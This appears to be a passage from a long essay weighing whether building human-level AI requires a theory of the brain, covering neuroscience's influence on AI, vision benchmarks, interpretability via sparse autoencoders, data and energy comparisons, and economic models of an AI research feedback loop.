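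Zador also admitted that he had expected language models to fail. He used to argue with researchers at Google and DeepMind that a system trained only on text could never be much good, because it had no experience of the physical world. For a while, ChatGPT failed when he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 produced a long explanation of the problem. Zador is one of the strongest advocates of borrowing from the brain, so his admission is better evidence than the same remark from a critic would be.

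Gershman accepts that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but concludes that ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". Neuroscientists took information theory from communications engineering and their models of memory partly from the physics of magnets. He argues that researchers can't find a principle in recordings unless they know what kind of pattern to look for. Jonas and Kording's failure to rediscover how a simple chip works supports this argument. If he is right, Allen and Greaves had the order backwards, and neuroscientists may get a theory of the brain from attempts to build intelligent machines.

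Researchers have also tried to measure how much AI owes to brain science by counting citations. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, followed AI papers back to 1950 and found that modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. Their project page, *evolution of AI*, also reports a declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science. In October 2026, Renato Duarte published a citation analysis of AI and neuroscience, *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, in The Transmitter. He found a growing but narrow connection, much of it through shared tools. In his view, recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little" in its machinery and operating principles.

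*Citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI*, one of two replies published by The Transmitter, proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, though it accepts that this is less quantitative. Hinton, for example, studied experimental psychology, and Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Citations also miss indirect influence, because an engineer who uses a convolutional network will probably cite a recent version of it rather than Hubel and Wiesel. But a person's training shows only that they could have brought ideas from one field to the other, and Hinton has said that he got the idea for dropout from noticing that the tellers at his bank kept changing.

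The second reply is that the number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience is rising. Their share of all AI papers could still be shrinking. If they went from 100 in 1,000 to 1,000 in 50,000, their number would rise tenfold while their share fell from 10 per cent to 2. Another part of the reply is that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain, but as dopamine shows, a parallel is not evidence of who had the idea first. The 2017 paper that introduced transformers cites no neuroscience.

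David Sussillo worked in both AI and neuroscience as the two fields separated. He has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding an academic post at Stanford, and he helped to model the prefrontal cortex with recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another. Ten years ago these brain-inspired networks looked like the future of speech and language software, but transformers replaced them. A transformer has no internal activity that continues through time, and it keeps track of word order by attaching a position to each word. The Transmitter notes that ChatGPT could not follow an instruction to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, at least without running a separate program.

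The introduction to Sussillo's interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still offer AI new ideas in the long term. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* lists flexibility and the efficient use of data and energy as things AI could still borrow, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) points to the great variety of the brain's cells. These are good reasons to fund neuroscience. But even in the most generous account of the history, engineers took hints from experiments that nobody could yet explain, changed them freely and later abandoned some of them. AI does owe something to brain science, but much less than we would expect if building AI required a theory of the brain.

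### Whether better AI resembles the brain more

Engineers might also have arrived at the brain's methods without meaning to. If there are only a few good ways to recognise an object, programs should become more like brains as they improve. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues reported strong evidence for this. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area that helps recognise objects, while the animals looked at 5,760 pictures of 64 objects. They then compared many artificial networks by how accurately each categorised objects and how well its internal activity predicted the recordings.

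The two measures rose together, with a correlation of 0.87. The team's best network explained about 48 per cent of the predictable variation in the responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, although nobody had fitted its internal features to the recordings. Training a network to recognise objects apparently made it more like the part of the brain that recognises them.

The link between a network's accuracy and its resemblance to the brain did not last. In 2018 a group that included DiCarlo introduced Brain-Score, a set of tests of how closely networks match the monkey visual system. They found that the match stopped improving reliably once networks classified more than about 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. In 2022 Thomas Fel, Thomas Serre and their colleagues compared 84 networks with people and found that the more accurate networks relied on parts of the picture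 that people did not use. Serre's group then reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that networks became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex as their accuracy rose.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to networks that match or exceed human accuracy. On three benchmarks covering perception and neural responses, the resemblance had levelled off, and in some cases it was getting worse. They suggest that the networks have learned visual strategies that primates don't use. According to the 2023 paper, however, larger networks behave more like people in some perceptual experiments. That paper also describes a training method that pushes a network to use the same parts of a picture as people do, which improved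 its match to neurons without making it less accurate. A network can therefore be both highly accurate and brain-like in its method, but ordinary training does not reliably produce both.

Even a good match between an AI network and the brain may be misleading. UA.News' *Researchers find a discrepancy between AI and brain mechanisms* reports a November 2026 study in which Kohitij Kar's team reversed the usual test, predicting a network's internal features from neurons instead of neurons from the features. Suppose a network has 1,000 features and only 400 resemble anything in the brain. In the usual test, a researcher can predict the neurons from those 400 and ignore the rest, so the network looks brain-like. The reversed test reveals the other 600, because the neurons can't predict them.

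Kar's team used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, plus 300 drawings and other stylised pictures. The networks' features predicted the neurons' responses well, but the neurons' responses predicted many of those features much less well. Comparisons between two brains did not show this imbalance. The features that matched the neurons also better predicted how people behave, which suggests that the networks contain something like the brain's method along with much else.

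Object-recognition programs kept improving after they had stopped becoming more like the brain. This is a disappointment for neuroscientists who hoped that better AI would automatically give them better models of the brain. It is also direct evidence against the claim that AI needs a theory of the brain, at least for recognising objects.

### Sparse coding and the inspection of AI

One idea from the study of V1 has found a new use in examining AI models. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding rebuilds a picture from as few features as possible. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere applied almost the same mathematics to the activity inside language models, using a small network called a sparse autoencoder. Training it means minimising

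*L* = |*x* − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|² + *λ* Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|.

Here *x* is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at one moment, *d*ᵢ is a pattern of activity that should represent one concept, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present. The two terms have the same roles as in the model of V1. The main difference is speed, because a sparse autoencoder learns to calculate the strengths in a single step, whereas Olshausen and Field's computer searched for the best ones for every patch of every picture.

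Anthropic researchers first split the activity of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 patterns, many of which had a clear meaning. In 2024 they extracted up to 34 million patterns from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When they forced this pattern to stay strongly active, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the pattern affected what the model wrote.

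Neuroscience deserves part of the credit for this method, but statisticians were developing similar penalties in the same years for problems unrelated to the brain. The method's results have been mixed. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built on sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests, and the team gave the approach a lower priority.

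Cammarata's recent work suggests that researchers may sometimes be able to interpret the neurons directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his re-examination of a neuron that responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. People had taken this as a sign that networks mix up unrelated concepts. He found that the neuron also responded to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointed objects. Hubel and Wiesel worked in much the same way when they varied what their cats saw. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replies that a neuron with an innocent meaning could still be part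 of a dangerous plan when it fires together with others.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zador and others, proposed a wider role for neuroscience. It argues that people are the only known example of general intelligence that copes well with unfamiliar situations, explores without too much danger and cooperates with others. Its suggestions include copying the way the senses represent the world, training AI partly on brain recordings and using neuroscientists' methods to look inside models.

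Some evidence supports the first suggestion. In 2020 Joel Dapello and his colleagues replaced the first stage of several convolutional networks with a fixed model of V1. The new versions did about 18 per cent better than the originals on a combined test of pictures that were blurred, damaged or slightly altered to fool a network. They were a few percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs, so a company competing only on that accuracy would have had no reason to use them.

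The brain's control of its own goals will be harder to copy. *What AI can learn from hunger*, also in The Transmitter, recommends studying how a few wants keep control of a much larger cognitive system. Engineers cannot copy this control until someone explains it, and much of it depends on the circuits that Byrnes expects to be hardest to understand.

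## What AI built without a brain theory can and cannot do

The sceptics of 2011 made specific claims about what AI lacked, which we can check against the systems of late 2026. Bray named conversation and human-level vision as unsolved, and thought it would be some time before a robot could play good tennis or cook a gourmet dinner from scratch. Allen and Greaves called AI narrow, rigid and brittle.

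| Missing in 2011 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes for human in short typed chats, less reliable in long spoken ones |
| Human-level vision | Equal to people on some tests, far behind on others |
| Tennis | Amateur standard at table tennis by 2024 |
| Cooking | Robots can tidy unfamiliar kitchens, but a gourmet dinner is unproven |
| Breadth ("narrow") | One model can prove theorems, write software and interpret chest X-rays |
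| Adaptability ("rigid") | Masters unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person |
| Reliability ("brittle") | Much better, but still fails some very easy questions |

Typed conversation is the clearest success. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then chose which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases when it had instructions to play a particular sort of person.

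Speech is harder than text for AI systems. In October 2026, the best score on tests of long spoken exchanges run by Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, was 60 per cent for systems that replied in text and 48 per cent for those that replied aloud. The best model scored 82 per cent on a similar written test.

### Proofs, puzzles and paid work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that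 work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force and was made with a great deal of help from AI. The dispute affects how much credit people deserve for the idea, but both sides relied heavily on AI to carry it out.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with the help of AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version by Alpöge, written in the proof-checking language Lean, that covers the generalized hypothesis, which extends the original to a whole family of related functions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a smaller advance. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped to reduce it to 186. The model also scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier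 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

Nobody needed a theory of how mathematicians' brains work to get these results. Bray's forecast that machines would match people at any specified intellectual task by about 2021 was too early, but it has proved more accurate than Allen and Greaves's pessimism. But mathematics suits machine learning unusually well because Lean can check proofs automatically, so success there is weak evidence about tasks that can't be checked that way.

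A better test of rigidity is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one.

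ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected people to keep one advantage over AI, needing fewer moves to work out a new game. But with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the November model, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize does not regard this as human-level AI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

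The Remote Labor Index is a more realistic test because it gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. A year later, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 per cent. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that fails nearly three projects in five cannot replace a freelancer, but the score has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

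### Seeing

The claim that AI needs a theory of the brain is more plausible for perception than for mathematics. People see without effort but cannot explain how they do it, and at the start of 2026 AI was still bad at some of the visual tasks people find easiest.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 puzzles like those in young children's books, such as following one line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow or finding the odd one out. The answers depend little on language or knowledge. Adults scored 94.1 per cent, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent. In a pilot study, it was about 20 per cent behind six-year-olds. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the best model counted the blocks in a three-dimensional pile correctly 20.5 per cent of the time, while people never made a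 mistake.

The models often lost track of a line where it crossed another, and they could not mentally rotate solid shapes. A person solves a maze by tracing the path by eye or with a pencil, but these models had to answer in words. When Chen and colleagues asked image generators to draw the answers instead, the results for following lines were promising but still unreliable.

Neuroscientists know something about how a brain follows a line. In 1998 Pieter Roelfsema and his colleagues trained monkeys to trace one of two curves mentally while keeping their eyes still. Neurons in V1 that responded to the traced curve fired more strongly than those that responded to the other curve. Engineers could try to copy this, but AI's vision has improved a great deal since January without doing so.

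*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 sets of visual tasks in September. The table gives some of the models' scores out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is in a picture | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Noticing fine differences | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
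| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Spatial relations in two dimensions | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial relations in three dimensions or several views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 63.1 | 95.0 |
| Answering questions about videos | 74.3 | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| Understanding driving scenes | 80.8 | 77.1 | 88.1 |

Many of these tests are public, so some answers may be in the training data, but the pattern of results is still informative. The models are best at interpreting pictures and worst at measuring or reproducing them exactly. GPT-6 Astra matches people at reading text in images and beats them at mathematics problems with diagrams. But its estimates of distance are less accurate than those of specialised programs, and when it worked with an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result showed five pins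 instead of four. It can also find cells in a slide of diseased tissue but cannot tell the types apart. It scored 23.8 at distinguishing them, compared with 82 for people.

Three other studies from 2026 suggest where the errors come from. One, led by Biyu J. He of New York University, appeared in *iScience* in September (Voss, 2026, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*). It compared how people and more than 200 networks recognized altered pictures of everyday things. Some pictures showed outlines of cats and butterflies filled with small crosses, according to cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. People named the animals easily because they relied on the outline, while most of the networks relied on the local pattern and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grille" or "chain mail". Networks trained on pictures together with text were more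 like people overall, but they lost this advantage when recognition depended on the whole shape.

*CueClash* (2026) reports a different mistake, in which leading models judge three-dimensional relations between objects from positions close to the flat plane of the picture. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested models on pictures that hide part of their structure. The three tasks were to work out which faces of a cube would be opposite each other after folding it from a flat pattern, to count the blocks in a tower, including hidden ones, and to count groups of squares that touch along their edges. GPT-5.5 scored 59.3, 33.3 and 28.3 per cent on these tasks, while thirty people averaged 80.8, 68.8 and 64.3 per cent.

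GPT-5.5 can write a short program that counts touching groups perfectly when given the grid as numbers. Part of the model's difficulty was therefore in reading the grid from the image, although Lin also found mistakes in the reasoning that followed. A model's ability can also vary greatly between tasks that look related. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), which bases its counting tests on how children develop, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 96 per cent on one set of questions and about 50 per cent on another.

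Models also score far below people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test that Scale Labs published in October with the startup Elorian. The Russian site iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes its 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through the gap between two parked ones, what someone intends to do, or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1 per cent. The median score of 25 models was 30.9 per cent, and the best, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 55.4 per cent on Scale Labs' leaderboard. Analysts examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94 per cent to failing to notice something in the picture and 5 per cent to bad logic. Letting the models reason for longer did not help, and sometimes made them worse.

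#### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how reliably models can do easy tasks. Their exam, published on 24 November, has 544 questions in families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in each of four separate attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. In one question, the model must list the colours of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 per cent of individual answers right and passed 92.4 per cent of the families. Claude Fable 5.2, despite its success at freelance work, passed 73.7 per cent of the families.

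If GPT-6.2 Astra made its mistakes at random, it would pass about 0.978¹⁶, or 70 per cent, of the families. Its actual result was much better, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, and it is very dependable on the rest. Human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, which is worse than the model, although they did not have to answer each question four times. The exam is also biased against AI, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

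Allen and Greaves's word "brittle" still fits those blind spots. Across all 18 models, about 73 per cent of the wrong answers were visual errors, most commonly misjudging a position, direction or path. People may also miscount mugs, but usually because there are many of them or they are rushing, and they can check by pointing at each one. Rasheed and colleagues found that models also counted better when they first used tools to mark each object.

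#### Whether the gap comes from ignorance of the brain

Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* explained in June why vision is a good test of whether data and computing power are enough for general intelligence. If models get dramatically better at mathematics and code but only slightly better at images, they may not be enough. At the time, Anthropic was advertising Claude Fable 5 as the best model for vision. GPT-6 Astra, released three months later, beat it in Rasheed and colleagues' tests by about 20 points on visual logic, 14 on three-dimensional relations and 13 on counting. OpenAI credits its new model to work on training, not to a discovery about the brain.

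This does not prove that training will close the rest of the gap. Training is most likely to succeed where a computer can generate endless pictures with known answers, as Lin's program does for cubes and grids. Nobody can generate reliable answers about who has authority in a room, and the poor results on Humanity's Sixth Sense show that extra reasoning does not make up for missing what is in the picture. An explanation of how people take in a scene at a glance might help a great deal here. But the best model already scores 55.4 per cent against the median model's 30.9, a large improvement that did not require such an explanation.

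### Robots in unfamiliar places

Rasheed and colleagues tested AI models by having each one control a simulated robot in a house, with only the view from the robot's camera and no map. GPT-6 Astra reached its target in 78 per cent of trials, and the next best model did so in 70 per cent. In one trial, furniture blocked the way to a pillow. GPT-6 Astra backed up, went around the furniture and found the pillow, which none of the other models managed.

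Real homes are harder because objects slip, bend and break. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed two-armed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. They put dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket, though they sometimes failed. The robots improved as the company trained them in more homes, and after about a hundred they did nearly as well as a robot trained in the test home itself. So they had learned something general about kitchens. Cooking a gourmet dinner would require much more, including judging heat and texture and recovering when a sauce goes wrong.

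Table tennis gives some indication of how a robot would do at Bray's game of tennis, though a tennis robot would also have to run around a court. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people. It beat all the beginners and lost to all the advanced players.

In the autumn of 2026, several groups tried controlling robots directly with general models such as GPT-6 Astra. Engineers had long assumed that robots need their own specially trained models. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compares several general models in this role. If the approach works well, progress in language and vision could carry over to robots. Physical skill is still the item on the 2011 list where AI has the furthest to go.

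### Learning on the job

Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares working with today's AI to having a brilliant, very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A model's weights normally stop changing when its training ends. The model can use information from the current conversation, but it loses that information when the conversation ends or becomes too long for its input, unless someone has saved it.

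Training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before. For example, a program with a single weight can learn to turn 2 into 3 by multiplying by 1.5. If it is then trained only to turn 4 into 5, gradient descent moves the weight to 1.25, and the program now turns 2 into 2.5. Large networks have the same problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can prevent much of it by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this takes far more computation than learning a single fact should.

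People learn a colleague's name without forgetting how to ride a bicycle. A leading theory is that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which absorbs them slowly. A detailed explanation of how this works could be very useful to engineers. Of the gaps in AI that critics attribute to ignorance of the brain, neuroscience seems most likely to help with this one.

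Engineers have found ways around AI models' limited memory. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work for details the notes left out. At its highest effort setting, the model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 98.6 per cent with one adapted to improve its memory, using the same weights. Better memory therefore closed nearly the whole gap to a full score on games that take a few hours at most.

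It is less clear that notes can replace years of experience. A lawyer who read a complete diary of someone else's career every morning would know the facts of every case but might still lack that person's judgment. An AI company can retrain its models on records of such work, but then the models learn at the company every few months rather than on the job.

### Learning from little data

The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

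Yann LeCun, whose network learned to read postal codes in 1989, argues that such comparisons leave out most of what a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, they have delivered about 115 trillion bytes in that time (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million). Llama 3's training tokens, at four bytes each, come to 60 trillion bytes. By this measure, the child has had more data than the model, though much of the child's data is repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next.

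But blind children learn to talk too, so sight cannot explain the difference in language. Part of the explanation must be that evolution has shaped the structure a child's brain starts with, and the rest may be a better way of learning. The gap is real, and critics are right that nobody fully understands how children learn language from so little input.

Researchers can also narrow this gap without a brain theory. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words or fewer, yet they outperformed some models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and language understanding. Changes to the network and the training method made this possible. These small models still know far less about the world than a large one, so they are not equal to a 13-year-old. A large model can also learn quickly after its initial training, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked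 out new games in fewer moves than people, but that training still requires a great deal of data.

### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a data centre of the time could do very roughly 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule of electricity. By that estimate, such a run used 1.7 × 10¹⁵ joules, or about 460 million kilowatt-hours, as much as some 130,000 brains use in their first twenty years.

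Running the model also takes energy. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of its games, while running GPT-6 Astra through the test cost at least $17,000. The $17,000 covers much more than electricity, and the people also cost more than their brains' energy, since ARC Prize paid each of them $115 a session.

The brain uses energy far more efficiently than AI does, and studying it may lead to better chips. But inefficiency makes AI expensive without making it less able. At ARC Prize's electricity price of 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for that training run would cost about $92 million. The largest companies can easily afford that, and millions of people can use the same trained model. Energy use could limit how quickly human-level AI spreads, but it is not evidence that people must understand the brain before they can build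 such AI.

### The best case for Marcus and LeCun

In July, before the autumn's proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 results, Marcus counted at most two of his ten feats as achieved. His deeper objection does not depend on that count. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he said that neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data, a weakness he had described in 1998. He also argued that the gains from making models bigger are an observed trend, not a law of nature, and could run out as Moore's law did.

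The animal outlines filled with crosses are good examples of the weakness Marcus describes, as are the easy questions that the best models still get wrong. Even Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calls the technology "very jagged" and accepts that it struggles with some very basic tasks. Sutton has also, unexpectedly, praised Marcus's criticism of language models, though he still believes in the bitter lesson. He objects that these models learn mainly from human writing rather than their own experience.

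However, GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, even though their rules, at least, were unlike anything it had practised. Marcus had also suggested that scaling was already fading, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in success on paid projects from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in a year. Scaling may not explain all of that rise, since companies have also changed how they train models and what tools they give them.

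Marcus proposes combining several specialised methods, since the mind has different parts that work in different ways. He admires AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, because it does one job extremely well. The recent successes already do some of this. Lean checks proofs by strict logical rules, and in one experiment GPT-6 Astra wrote separate programs to find its way through a maze, fight guards and predict patrols. An engineer can combine methods like these without knowing how the brain's parts work together.

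LeCun argues that a system trained mainly to predict text will never understand the physical world well enough to plan in it, as a cat can when it jumps onto a shelf. He wants AI to learn by predicting a simplified description of what will happen next in a video, rather than every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at his own company.

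The results on robots and Humanity's Sixth Sense support this argument, since the best models still miss things about cars, rooms and people that anyone can see. LeCun's alternative has also had some success. In 2025 his team at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded about 65 to 80 per cent of the time. The idea is partly based on how animals seem to learn, but the method is machine learning and did not require a theory of how animal brains work.

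## Whether human-level AI would lead to runaway improvement

Good and Chalmers both expected that machines as good as people at research would design better machines. But research usually gets harder as it advances, and a slightly better machine may not make up for the added difficulty. For human-level AI to lead to a singularity, each improvement would therefore have to add more to the research effort than the next improvement requires.

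### A race between workers and work

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, studies the simplest version of the loop, in which AI systems do all AI research and improve only software, while the supply of chips stays fixed. Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI systems of the same ability. The important quantity, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done on the problem so far.

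Suppose *r* is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2 to the power 1/1.25, or 1.74, times as much research as the last, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. A fixed number of people would need 74 per cent longer for each doubling. But when efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips, so the next doubling takes them only 0.87 times as long as the last.

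In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes 12 months.

| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 46 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 87 |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. If *r* is 1.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into 93 months, although physical limits would stop the process long before that. When *r* is below 1, there is no explosion, but if *r* is 0.8, software still becomes 32 times as efficient in a little over seven years.

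The model assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, that *r* stays constant, and that nobody has to wait for experiments or training runs, all of which favour an explosion. But it counts only the number of AI researchers and ignores the possibility that they also become cleverer, which makes an explosion look less likely. Eth and Davidson expect a company with fully automated research to run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so the first doubling could come much faster even if progress then slowed down.

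### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster, which puts *r* above 1. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development has unusually good records.

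*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of almost exactly 1. It combines an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year with growth in AI companies' staff and chips, which have been roughly tripling each year. But the paper lists several other estimates of efficiency, and these give very different values when combined with the same growth in effort.

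| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied *r* | Next doubling after one of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 39 months |
| 2.5 times (the largest models) | 0.83 | 14 months |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 12 months |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 11 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 8 months |

The first three rows cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the last two cover every stage of training. Reasonable researchers can therefore estimate *r* to be above or below the threshold.

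The difference between the first two rows is a problem for the whole model, because it suggests that many software improvements help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which an AI model's capability is its training computing multiplied by the smaller of that computing and the quality of its algorithms. With 10 units of computing, raising the quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

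Cunningham and colleagues also dropped the assumption that AI does all the research, and asked how much each improvement in models must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If *r* is 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

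Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an exaggeration, but even if it is accurate, the gain is only about 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. The engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself over that period, although the gain from each point appears to be rising. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

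### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion assume very fast growth without enough evidence. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

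The fact is right, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. Research effort on chips grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which gives an *r* of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, figures from the same economists imply an *r* of only about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but if the research workforce had doubled each time the result doubled, progress would have slowed only in the second.

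Allen and Greaves's complexity brake described human specialists, whose discoveries do not increase their number. The model of AI research also has a brake, whatever the value of *r*, because each doubling takes more work than the last. This brake prevents an explosion only if the work grows faster than the number of AI researchers. Even if it does not prevent one at first, it could do so later if *r* falls as the easy improvements run out.

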